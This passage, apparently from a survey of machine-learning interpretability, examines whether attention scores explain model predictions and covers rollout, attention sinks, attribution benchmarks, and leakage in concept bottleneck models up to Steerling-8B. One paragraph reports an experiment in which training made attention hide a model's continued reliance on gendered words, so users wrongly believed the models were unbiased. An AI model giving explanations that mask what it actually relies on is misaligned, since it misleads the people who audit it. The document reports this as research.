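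The IMDB scores that gave the simple model an F1 of 0.700 came from an adversary trained with that same larger λ. So a recurrent network can make excellent predictions with high scores on seemingly useless words, because the hidden states at those words contain information from the rest of the review. A model that sees only the words themselves makes much worse predictions when it has to use the same scores. These results fit the example of "waste" and "was" better than they fit either paper's title.

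Another limit of the guiding test is that it shows only whether the high-scoring words are informative about the review's label, not whether the recurrent network relied on them, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. Similarly, an activation pattern shows which electrodes pick up a brain signal but not which ones the decoder uses. The test may also be too easy to pass. The recurrent network computed its scores after reading the whole review, so the scores can pass some context to a model that is supposed to have none. For example, if the network gives "brilliant" a high score only in reviews it has already judged to be positive, the score itself reveals part of the answer.

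Training can even make attention scores misleading. In an experiment by Pruthi and others that Bibal and colleagues describe, the training data were gender-biased, and training penalised attention to words such as "he" and "she". The resulting models, one of them a bidirectional LSTM, gave those words little attention but still relied on them. Users who saw the attention scores wrongly believed that the models were unbiased.

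### Whether rankings should agree

Both sides in 2019 treated disagreement with gradients as evidence against attention. Neely and colleagues question this. Two rankings can differ without either being wrong, because a ranking captures only a small part of what a model does. Nobody knows the correct order for the dozens of words in a review that hardly matter, either. Neely and colleagues compared attention with LIME and several methods based on gradients or on changes inside the network. In recurrent models, the other methods had an average correlation of 0.43 with one another and 0.18 with attention.

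Their results support the objection for some tasks but not others. The table shows correlations in the recurrent model for three of the methods. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank text to the real one, and DeepLIFT traces how the network's internal numbers differ between the two texts.

| Methods compared | IMDB | Does one sentence follow from another? |
|---|---|---|
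| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Attention and each of the three | 0.20–0.25 | 0.22–0.32 |

For pairs of sentences, attention agrees with the other methods about as well as they agree with one another, so its low correlations are not evidence against it. On movie reviews, the other methods agree fairly well with one another but less well with attention. They could all share a mistake, since Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT work in related ways, but LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs and still agrees with them much more than attention does.

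Kendall's τ may also exaggerate the problem, because it gives a pair of unimportant words as much influence as a pair that includes "waste". Jain and Wallace recognised this but replied that noise from unimportant words should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which exceeded attention's correlation with leave-one-out by more than 0.2 on average. Mohankumar and colleagues instead used Pearson's correlation, which depends on the sizes of the scores and so gives more influence to words that stand out. For an ordinary LSTM on IMDB, they found a correlation of 0.80 between attention and gradients, which rose to 0.89 after their repair. The 0.37 therefore doesn't measure how faithful attention is in general. The contrast with 0.65 is sounder evidence, because both figures come from the same reviews and the same formula.

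*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the study, urges researchers to stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. It suggests trying several methods and having people judge which explanations match human intuition for the task. That may be a reasonable way to choose what to show a content moderator reviewing an appeal. But it tests whether an explanation is plausible, so it can't replace the tests that shuffle or remove scores.

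### An explanation among several

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention scores provide "an explanation; not *the* explanation". If a review calls a film both "brilliant" and "moving", highlighting either word may be a fair account of a positive prediction, and neither account rules out the other. Jain and Wallace had already accepted that someone might be content with one sufficient explanation, though they would prefer a model to highlight all the good ones.

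This defence works for "brilliant" and "moving" because either word, by itself, is evidence that the reviewer liked the film, but the word "was" is not evidence of anything. The hidden state at "was" may support the prediction, but a user who sees the word highlighted can't tell what that state contains.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) gives the best evidence for attention as a guide to hidden states. It estimates how much information each hidden state contains about the model's output. With a bidirectional LSTM and the type of attention used in most of these studies, states with higher scores tended to contain more, though the order was unreliable when scores were close together. Some of a state's information about the output can come from other words, so this result doesn't apply to the words a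 display would highlight.

### Why not use a saliency method?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. In most of the papers in the dispute, the goal is to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, usually to help the model's developer. Input saliency methods are designed for this. One multiplies each word's embedding by its gradient, and another blanks out a word and measures the change in the output. Both take into account the whole calculation from the words to the prediction, whereas attention scores describe one step in the middle, after the encoder has mixed information from different words. Researchers who judge attention by how well it matches gradients might as well use the gradients, which take one line of code to compute.

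This is hard to answer for recurrent models. Bibal and colleagues reply that attention improves performance, so it would be convenient if it also explained the model. They add that the dispute has led to repairs such as the one by Mohankumar and colleagues. Convenience is a reason to work on repairs, but not a reason to trust the scores of an unrepaired model.

Saliency methods also have faults. Blanking out a word can make a review unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason and not because the word was important. Neely and colleagues cite a study in which LIME and SHAP tended to give the top rank to a word that contributed nothing. Bastings and Filippova concede that one score per word cannot fully explain a deep network, because it leaves out how words work together. Saliency methods are also post-hoc, so a developer who needs one can no longer read the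 explanation directly from the model, as attention seemed to allow.

### What the dispute settled

The two sides disagreed less about the experiments than about what to call the results. Wiegreffe and Pinter leave open that attention may give a plausible account of a prediction, while Jain and Wallace asked for a faithful one. On faithfulness, the results for recurrent models with ordinary hidden states show fairly clearly that a high score on a word does not establish that the word was responsible for the output, even when it looks like a good reason. But the scores are not arbitrary, since the original model's scores helped a simpler model on all four datasets. A developer can therefore use them to guess which words matter, then check the guess by deleting those words and running the model again.

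Researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness in a model that mixes context. Comparing rankings assumes that one of them is correct, and removing words creates unnatural texts. Bibal and colleagues list this as an open problem and add that most researchers used only one or two tasks of their own choice, which makes their results hard to combine.

For movie reviews, a model can avoid the problem by processing each word alone. In the experiments by Mohankumar and colleagues, such a model was 88.3% accurate on IMDB, 1.2 points below the LSTM. In this model, a word's score times its value is its exact contribution to the log odds, with no information from other words mixed in. On questions that need one fact from a short story, processing each word alone would cut accuracy from 99% to 42%, because the answer depends on how the words fit together. Most language tasks are more like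 these questions, and the transformers now used for them mix context repeatedly. In the continuing debate over transformers, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) sides with Bastings and Filippova, while *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defends a corrected form of attention.

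## Attention scores in transformers, from BERT to current language models

The classifiers in the 2019 experiments computed one attention score per word. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has many attention mechanisms, called heads, and each head computes a score for every pair of tokens. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it computes 144 × 10,000 = 1.44 million scores for a text of 100 tokens.

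BERT is a transformer, like the language models that followed it. In each head, every token's hidden state produces a query, a key and a value vector, all of them lists of numbers. The score that token i gives to token j depends on how well i's query matches j's key. After the usual rescaling, the scores αᵢⱼ are positive and sum to one for each i. The head's output for token i is then

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

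Here xⱼ is the hidden state of token j, and f(xⱼ) is its value vector after a last multiplication by fixed weights.

The layer adds the outputs of its heads to the token's existing hidden state. This addition, called a residual connection, lets information pass through the layer without going through attention. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Current language models such as Llama work in much the same way, except that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Researchers call such models decoders.

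In the first layer, an attention score refers to a single token. In later layers, it refers to a hidden state that earlier layers have mixed with others, so drawing the score as a line between two words can be misleading. Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). A token's share of its own hidden state shrinks from layer to layer but usually remains the largest, and most of the rest comes from nearby tokens. The word at a position therefore still partly indicates what its hidden state contains, but less so in later layers.

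### Following scores through the layers

Combining the attention scores of all layers is one way to trace hidden states back to words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout for this in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. The method averages the heads in each layer, averages the result with the identity matrix at equal weight to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices together across layers.

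Suppose a text has two tokens, A and B, and A attends only to itself. B's attention score for A is 0.6 in the first layer and 0.2 in the second, which rollout halves to 0.3 and 0.1. In the second layer, B receives 0.1 from A directly. The other 0.9 comes from B's own hidden state, 0.3 of which came from A in the first layer. Rollout therefore attributes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 of B's final hidden state to A, although the second layer's score was only 0.2.

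Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, ranked the words by how much the prediction changed, and compared this ranking with the rankings from attention. The table shows the average rank correlations.

| Scores | First layer | Third layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
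| Rollout up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Rollout over all six layers was much better than the raw scores of the last layer but hardly better than those of the first, where each score still corresponds to one word. Rollout also did badly on a small BERT model that classified movie reviews, where its correlation with gradients was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

Rollout uses only attention scores, so it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and it assumes the residual connection always accounts for half. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout's results as a description of how attention spreads, not as the exact path of the hidden states.

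In decoders, rollout also favours the beginning of the text, as Abnar and Zuidema warned, because every token can attend to the first few tokens but only the last can attend to the whole text. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a decoder and tested whether it could find the relevant passage in a reading-comprehension dataset. Rollout's average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, which weakens the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output.

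### Different scores with the same output

Brunner and colleagues proved that the scores in a single head are not unique once the text is long enough. They compare the number of tokens, n, with the number of entries in each of the head's value vectors, which is 64 in BERT-base.

1. Take the scores that one token gives to all n tokens, and call the changes to them c₁ to cₙ. The head's output stays the same if Σ cⱼ f(xⱼ) = 0. Because the value vectors come from lists of 64 numbers, this amounts to at most 64 linear equations.
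2. The new scores must still sum to one, so the changes must sum to zero. That is a 65th equation.
3. Linear equations that all equal zero have a solution other than all zeros whenever there are more unknowns than equations. With 66 or more tokens, such a solution exists.
4. The new scores must also be positive. The original ones are, because the rescaling never gives exactly zero, so the changes only need to be small enough. If some set of changes works, half of it works too, and so does a quarter, which means there are infinitely many alternatives.

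For a text of exactly 65 tokens, the proof gives alternatives only if the scores don't have to sum to one. For 512 tokens, a common length for BERT, there are at least 447 independent ways to change the scores.

A small example has three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Scores of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give

0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2

and scores of (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) give

0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 = 2

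The middle token has the highest score in one case and the lowest in the other. The later layers receive the value 2 in both cases, so the model's prediction would be the same.

The head computes only one set of scores for a given text, so the proof doesn't make them arbitrary. But part of the pattern has no effect on the output, and a reader can't tell which part from the scores alone. Spreading the attention over the middle token's neighbours would have given the same result, so its score of 0.6 doesn't show that the result depended on singling it out.

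### Effective and efficient attention

Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part that has no effect and call what remains effective attention. In the example, both sets of scores have the same effective attention, (1/7, 2/7, 3/7), which again gives an output of 2.

These numbers sum to 6/7, and in other cases some are negative, so they are no longer shares of a whole. They are also hard to interpret because effective attention is the smallest set of multipliers that gives the right output, so the original scores affect it only through that output. The third token has the highest number here because its value is the largest, even though its attention score was only 0.2 in the first case.

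Effective attention is more useful for showing which peaks don't matter. In BERT's middle layers, many heads give high scores to the separator, a marker placed after each passage of the input. These peaks disappear in the effective scores, as do the sharp peaks on punctuation in the last layers. The raw and effective scores are normally identical for texts of up to 64 tokens. On Wikipedia passages, their correlation fell as the texts got longer.

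Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the new scores in the proof are chosen freely, whereas a real head has to compute them from queries and keys. These also have only 64 numbers per token, which limits the tables of scores a head can produce. Scores are therefore "more identifiable" in long texts than the proof suggests, though still not guaranteed to be unique. They also changed the design so that value vectors can be as long as a token's full embedding. This makes the scores unique for much longer texts, and they found no loss of accuracy on ten text-classification datasets.

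Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's 2019 objection, this one concerns whether a model could have produced different attention scores, not whether its output depends on the scores it did produce.

*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* proposes a correction called efficient attention, which removes less than effective attention does, so that the scores still sum to one. In the example, both sets of scores become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The paper also claims to prove that efficient scores are never negative, but this is wrong, since with the same three values, scores of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) become about (0.76, 0.33, −0.09). The main experimental result, which doesn't depend on that claim, is that pairs of very different score patterns that led to the same prediction had the same efficient scores, up to rounding.

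### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT is an early example of an attention sink, a token that attracts high scores from many others whatever the text is about. In current language models, the sink is usually the first token. The scores in a head have to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add for some token must still put its attention somewhere. If it puts nearly all of it on a token whose value vector is close to zero, its output is close to zero too. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this from the inequality

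‖Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ‖ ≤ Σⱼ αⱼ‖vⱼ‖

where vⱼ is the value vector of token j and ‖vⱼ‖ is its norm, or length. The residual connection then passes on the old hidden state almost unchanged.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) propose measuring a token's contribution as αᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖, the attention score times the norm of the value vector. The heart failure model RETAIN needed the same correction, since a visit's contribution was its attention score times its value.

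On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the correction showed that separators and punctuation contributed little in BERT despite their very high scores. The rank correlation between the score and the norm of the value vector was −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Heads that gave separators the highest scores therefore tended to have the smallest value vectors for them. BERT also reduces the influence of common words such as "the" through their value vectors, although their scores are about as high as those of rare words. In a German–English translation model, the corrected scores matched words with their translations more accurately than the raw scores did.

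Newer models show the same pattern. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared the first token with others in five open models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. The norm of the first token's value vector was typically 5% to 30% of the norm for an ordinary token in the same head. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how such a token attracts attention. A few numbers in its hidden state grow into the thousands. Each layer rescales the hidden state before computing attention, and this shrinks the other numbers so much that the resulting vector is nearly the same whatever the token was. In some heads, the key computed from this vector closely matches the queries of almost all other tokens.

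Some sinks do affect the output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions, and multiplying the attention score by the vector's norm would reveal this. A sink with a small value vector can matter too. According to *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), a sink adds roughly the same small vector to every token, and strengthening that vector's direction improved the performance of multimodal models.

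A norm is also never negative, so it can't show whether a token counts for or against an output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input that each of nine explanation methods ranked highest and checked whether the model became less confident. It often became more confident, which meant the highlighted word or image region had been evidence against the prediction. Raw attention and attention times norm were among the worst methods on this test. Methods that multiplied attention by its gradient, which can be positive or negative, did much better.

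*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that heads attending to the same token can have opposite effects. In its experiment, the prompt contained a false statement, and the model could either repeat the false word or give the true answer it had learned in training. Several heads attended to the false word and made the model more likely to repeat it, while two others attended mainly to the same word and made the model less likely to repeat it. A map of the attention scores would not distinguish the two kinds of head.

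### Nested brackets

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied a task with a known rule. A transformer reads a string of brackets such as "[()(" and predicts what may come next. A closing bracket has to match the last opening bracket that is still open, so the only closing bracket allowed here is ")". The obvious solution is for each token to attend to that last open bracket, and some earlier work had found attention patterns that looked like this.

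Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can do the task perfectly without such a pattern. They considered two-layer models whose first layer records only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Under mild conditions, such a model can be right for strings of any length only if matched pairs cancel out in the second layer. In simplified form, the condition is

(score × value of the opening bracket) + (score × value of its closing bracket) = 0

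A matched pair of brackets must add nothing to the attention output. Inserting the same pair into a string thousands of times doesn't change the correct prediction, but if the pair added anything to the output, thousands of copies would outweigh the rest, and the model could no longer identify which bracket was still open.

The condition barely constrains the attention scores, and even equal scores for all tokens can satisfy it. Suppose every opening bracket has a value vector that encodes its type and depth, and its closing bracket has the same vector with the opposite sign. In "[()(", the vectors of the matched pair in the middle cancel, and the remaining sum encodes "[" at depth one and "(" at depth two. Later parts of the network can use this sum to determine that ")" is the only closing bracket allowed. The value vectors contain all the information about the string's structure, and a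 plot of the attention scores would show the same value for every token.

Such solutions also occur in practice. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers on strings with two kinds of bracket, nested up to four deep. All were at least 97% accurate, but most of their attention patterns didn't track the last open bracket. The patterns also varied with the random numbers used at the start of training. Across 40 training runs, the average difference between two patterns was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for patterns generated at random. When they fixed the first layer in advance, the difference fell to 0.24, so a more constrained design can make training runs produce more similar patterns.

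Measuring how completely matched pairs cancelled out was more informative than looking at the attention patterns. Models with better cancellation were more accurate on strings about 16 times as long as those in training, and adding a penalty for poor cancellation improved accuracy on long strings. This measure combines attention scores with value vectors, much as the correction for sinks does.

Wen and colleagues also prove that two large transformers can compute entirely different things yet look identical to someone who inspects only one weight matrix. The paper's results count against interpreting one component by itself. Wen and colleagues say the results don't rule out readable attention patterns or conflict with work that traces a computation through several components.

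### Moving attention in current language models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether extra attention to certain tokens changes what a decoder does. They hypothesized that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry context forward. They added a bonus to these tokens' attention scores, before the rescaling, in every head of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama models.

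The strongest bonus raised average attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%, but the absolute increase was small. In OPT-1.3B, for example, the average score rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant improvement in how well they retained context. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got slightly worse at long ones, so the net effect was about zero. The larger Llama model got worse, but that result comes from only two runs.

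These results suggest that attention averaged over all heads is a poor guide to what a model uses, but the test was weak. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five places back, and a uniform bonus doesn't show the effect of changing only the few heads that matter for a task.

In the other test, the model read four sentences with invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three. The table compares the results with how much average attention falls as distance increases from 5 to 80 tokens.

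| Model | Fall in attention | Right name first, at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

Between the Llama model and OPT-1.3B, the one that lost more attention did worse, as one would expect if attention mattered. Dangal and Shakya write that this gap is the opposite of what the fall in attention would predict. Comparing three models that differ in many other ways can't settle the question. Better support for their view is that OPT-1.3B found the right name more often as the distance grew, from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80, while its attention fell. This evidence is also uncertain, because the longer distances put more text between the four names.

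### Attention in attribution benchmarks

Attribution methods give each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Huang and Chan (2026) compared several of them on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. The sufficiency test keeps mostly the high-scoring words and measures how well the output is preserved. The comprehensiveness test removes mostly those words and measures how much the output changes. Earlier versions of these tests had favoured methods that kept more words, so Huang and Chan made every method keep the same number on average. Higher is better on both tests, and each cell gives the average for Llama, then Mistral.

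| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.493 / 0.461 | 0.768 / 0.507 |
| Input times gradient | 0.504 / 0.467 | 0.878 / 0.493 |
| Grad-ELLM (attention combined with gradients) | 0.487 / 0.454 | 0.919 / 0.520 |
| Random scores | 0.427 / 0.365 | 0.779 / 0.499 |

Raw attention was clearly better than chance on sufficiency and nearly as good as input times gradient. On comprehensiveness, it was no better than random scores for one model and barely better for the second. Input times gradient did slightly worse than random scores for the second model, so the test may not separate good methods from bad ones very well. Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM was the best on comprehensiveness for both models.

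Tracing an answer back to the prompt is harder when a language model writes out its reasoning. Suppose a prompt mentions 12 apples, the model writes "12 − 5 = 7", and then it answers "7". The answer may attend mostly to the "7" in the calculation, so a method that counts only direct links to the prompt attributes little of the answer to the apples. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, apply the idea behind rollout to the generated text. If 0.9 of the influence on the answer comes from the calculation, and 0.8 of the influence on the calculation comes from the sentence about apples, that sentence gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 through the calculation. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, this made attributions more faithful, with average gains of up to 40%. Like rollout, the method discards negative influence.

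### Heads that copy text

Some attention heads have scores that a person can interpret. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) mentions work by Wu and others on "retrieval heads", which copy information directly from the model's input. When such a head copies a word, it gives that word a high score and then raises the word's probability in the output.

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found such heads in two language models that answered questions by quoting a passage. In Vicuna, one head in layer 18 attended almost exclusively to the words of the answer, and the paper uses this head to trace answers to their source. Other heads involved in the task also attended to the answer, but spread their scores over other words too. In Llama-3-8B, the useful heads also gave some attention to the first token, so a reader has to ignore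 the sink before picking the highest score.

### Learning which heads to trust

Most heads don't copy text, and nobody can tell from a head's position in the network what it does. Cohen-Wang and colleagues let the data decide. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient and computes the influence of a piece of text s as

influence of s = Σ θₕ × (attention that head h gives to s, averaged over the generated text)

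where the sum runs over all heads in all layers. To learn the coefficients θₕ, they took 2,000 examples, hid random halves of the text from the model 32 times for each, and recorded how the probability of the original answer changed. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted these changes. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Explaining a new answer afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run, whereas methods that hide parts of the text afresh for every answer need at least 32 runs for similar quality.

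In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the kicker Neil Rackers's shortest field goal from a report on an American football game. The answer included the distances of all three goals: 27, 21 and 25 yards. A head in layer 19 gave high scores to exactly these numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to words unrelated to the question. The average score over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary word. AT2's scores were highest for words related to the answer.

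On four datasets of questions and news summaries, AT2 was about as accurate as the methods that repeat the hiding for every answer, and consistently better than gradients. Simply averaging the heads worked much worse, especially for Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as ones learned from the task itself, which suggests that a head's usefulness doesn't change much from task to task. AT2 also worked on a model that reasons before it answers, where it traced conclusions back to the model's written reasoning. Using AT2 to remove unimportant passages from the input improved the answers to a set of difficult questions.

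AT2 is still a post-hoc explanation. It uses a sum to approximate the effect of removing text, so it can miss cases where two passages matter only together. It also measures how much a passage influences a model's statement, and a passage can influence a statement without justifying it.

### When the scores are informative

Attention scores in a large model are most informative about where it got a name, number or phrase that it repeats from its input. Even then, someone must first have shown, by changing a given attention head or hiding text, that the head carries such information to the output. For such a head, a high score on "21" in the football report is good evidence that the model took the number from there. The score is less conclusive if the number appears several times or if the model could have known it from training. Hiding the sentence and running the model again would settle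 most of these cases.

The scores are much less informative about judgements that draw on a whole text, such as whether a review is positive, because the relevant information may reach the output through many heads, residual connections and feed-forward networks. For an untested head, a high score shows only which position the head reads from. Multiplying the score by the norm of the value vector shows how much the head takes from that position, but the effect on the output still depends on what later layers do with it. Language models such as Backpack and Steerling-8B are designed to avoid this problem by including parts that people can read directly.

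## Learned concepts as features: bird photographs and readable language models

Even an exact weight on one pixel or one entry of a hidden state means little to a person. In a concept bottleneck model, one network scores a photograph for named attributes such as wing colour, and a simple layer predicts the answer from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern image networks.

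Their bird task has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes. An image network scores the attributes, and a linear layer computes a total for each species s:

total for s = bₛ + wₛ₁c₁ + wₛ₂c₂ + … + wₛ₁₁₂c₁₁₂

The c's are the attribute scores and the w's are fixed weights. If "black wings" has a score of 1.5 and a weight of 2 for crows, it adds 3 points to the crow total. There are 22,400 weights, too many to read through. But for one photograph and one species, a person can rank the 112 contributions, as in the credit score.

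In the other task, the model grades knee arthritis from X-rays by first scoring ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. A small three-layer neural network then turns those scores into a grade, so no sign has a single weight. A radiologist can still overwrite a sign's score and see how the predicted grade changes. If the model mistook a flaw in the image for a bone spur, correcting that score can also correct the prediction. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network.

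These corrections change the model's scores, not the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Lowering the swelling score changes the model's prediction, even though reducing the swelling itself would not cure the arthritis.

### What the bottleneck costs

Koh and colleagues trained their models in three ways. In independent training, the last layer learns from the true attribute labels and meets predicted scores only in use. In sequential training, the attribute network comes first, and the last layer then learns from its scores. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

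(error on the species) + λ × (error on the attributes)

where λ sets how much the attributes matter. The table also includes an ordinary network. Its attribute error comes from a post-hoc method that tries to read the attributes out of the network's hidden states.

| Model | Wrong species | Wrong attributes | Error in arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
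| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by six or seven percentage points. Joint training recovered most of that loss. An attribute error of 3.4% means about four wrong attributes per photograph.

The attribute scores may be less well grounded than they look because of how the birds were labelled. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", even if its wings were out of view. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that all images of a species therefore have identical labels, and that most later work uses this version of the data. A network can get the "black wings" label right by recognising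 a crow from its beak, in which case its score for that label would have little to do with wings.

### How a concept score carries other information

Suppose a model scores "yellow wing" at 0.02 for most birds without yellow wings, but at 0.2 for those photographed on sand. All of these scores round to "no", but the last layer receives the unrounded numbers and can use them to pick out shorebirds. If the weight on "yellow wing" is 3, the score adds 0.6 to the total for a sandpiper photographed on sand. That contribution is exact, but it is labeled "yellow wing" when it mostly reflects the sand.

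This is called leakage. Earlier researchers had found it in jointly trained models, where the last layer's errors lead the attribute network to pass on any useful information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that it also happens when the attribute network is trained without any information about the final task.

They used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", but removed all fours and fives from the data, so the true label for both concepts was always "no". They trained a network to predict the two concepts, froze it, and trained a second network to tell from the first network's two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The true labels contain no information about that, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

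This happens because a score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". Some digits look more like a four than others do, so the score also indicates where the image lies among the other digits. The "four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone distinguished odd digits from even ones 86% of the time. Meaningless concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, also leaked information in this way, and using more of them leaked more information.

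Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In an artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent quantities and asked whether at least two were positive. One jointly trained model had concepts for only the first two. The answer is yes if both of these are positive and no if neither is, but it depends on the third quantity if only one is. The best possible AUC from the two true labels is 0.875. The model reached 0.999 because its two concept scores also carried information about the third quantity. Anyone reading the model's last step would have wrongly concluded that the first two concepts determine the answer.

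The obvious fixes only partly work. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled score to capture whatever the named concepts missed, but it did not do so reliably and sometimes carried information about the named concepts. Forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated also failed, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Rounding every score to yes or no removes the fine differences, but a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts still captured a good deal about the digits. Rounding is still a useful check, because if a model predicts much better from unrounded scores, its list of concepts probably lacks something the task needs.

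### Measuring leakage

Most recent measures compare a concept's score with its true label. Task leakage is present when the score contains more information about the answer than the label does:

I(score; answer) > I(label; answer)

Here I is mutual information, often measured in bits. Whether a digit is odd or even carries one bit of information if both are equally common. Predicting it correctly 69% of the time requires at least 0.1 bits. Labels that are always "no" contain no information, so the digit model leaked at least a tenth of the answer. Interconcept leakage is a similar measure of the information that the scores contain about one another.

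*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both for four designs, with one training run each:

| Design | Task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding (a list of numbers per concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The second row is consistent with a warning in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Concept embeddings improve accuracy by giving each concept more room, but that room can also hold information unrelated to the concept. The energy-based model in the last row predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. There is therefore no reason for its concept scores to leak, but they also don't explain the prediction, so the row isn't the success it appears to be.

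Other measures are based on predictions rather than information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts the concepts from least to most related to the answer and compares how well learned scores and true labels predict that answer. If a learned score predicts well where its label predicts badly, the score must contain extra information. In the paper's example, a model that has to output "male" encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Checking concept accuracy would not reveal this, because the model can still be right about who is young.

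Leakage measures depend on a second model, which estimates how much information the scores contain. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the choice of this model affects how stable the measurement is. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage.

Some designs add a bypass, a second route from the input to the last layer, because their concepts are incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) classifies this as a direct route for leakage. Gao and colleagues still count such models as transparent designs, but say they give up some faithfulness for performance. A bypass has an advantage over a leaking concept because a reader can see how much of the prediction went through the bypass.

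### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs put a concept bottleneck with a bypass into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built it. The performance and readability results below are all the developer's own.

Most language models write one token after another. Steerling-8B starts from a block of 64 blanks and fills in the most certain one first. For each position, a transformer with 32 layers produces a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers, and a concept module then breaks h into three parts:

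h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each Kᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that belongs to one of 33,732 named concepts, and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how active that concept is at this position. The Uⱼ and uⱼ do the same for 101,196 concepts that the model forms for itself, without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. To get the score of an output token y, the model multiplies h by that token's own weights W_y, so the score splits in the same way:

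score of y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

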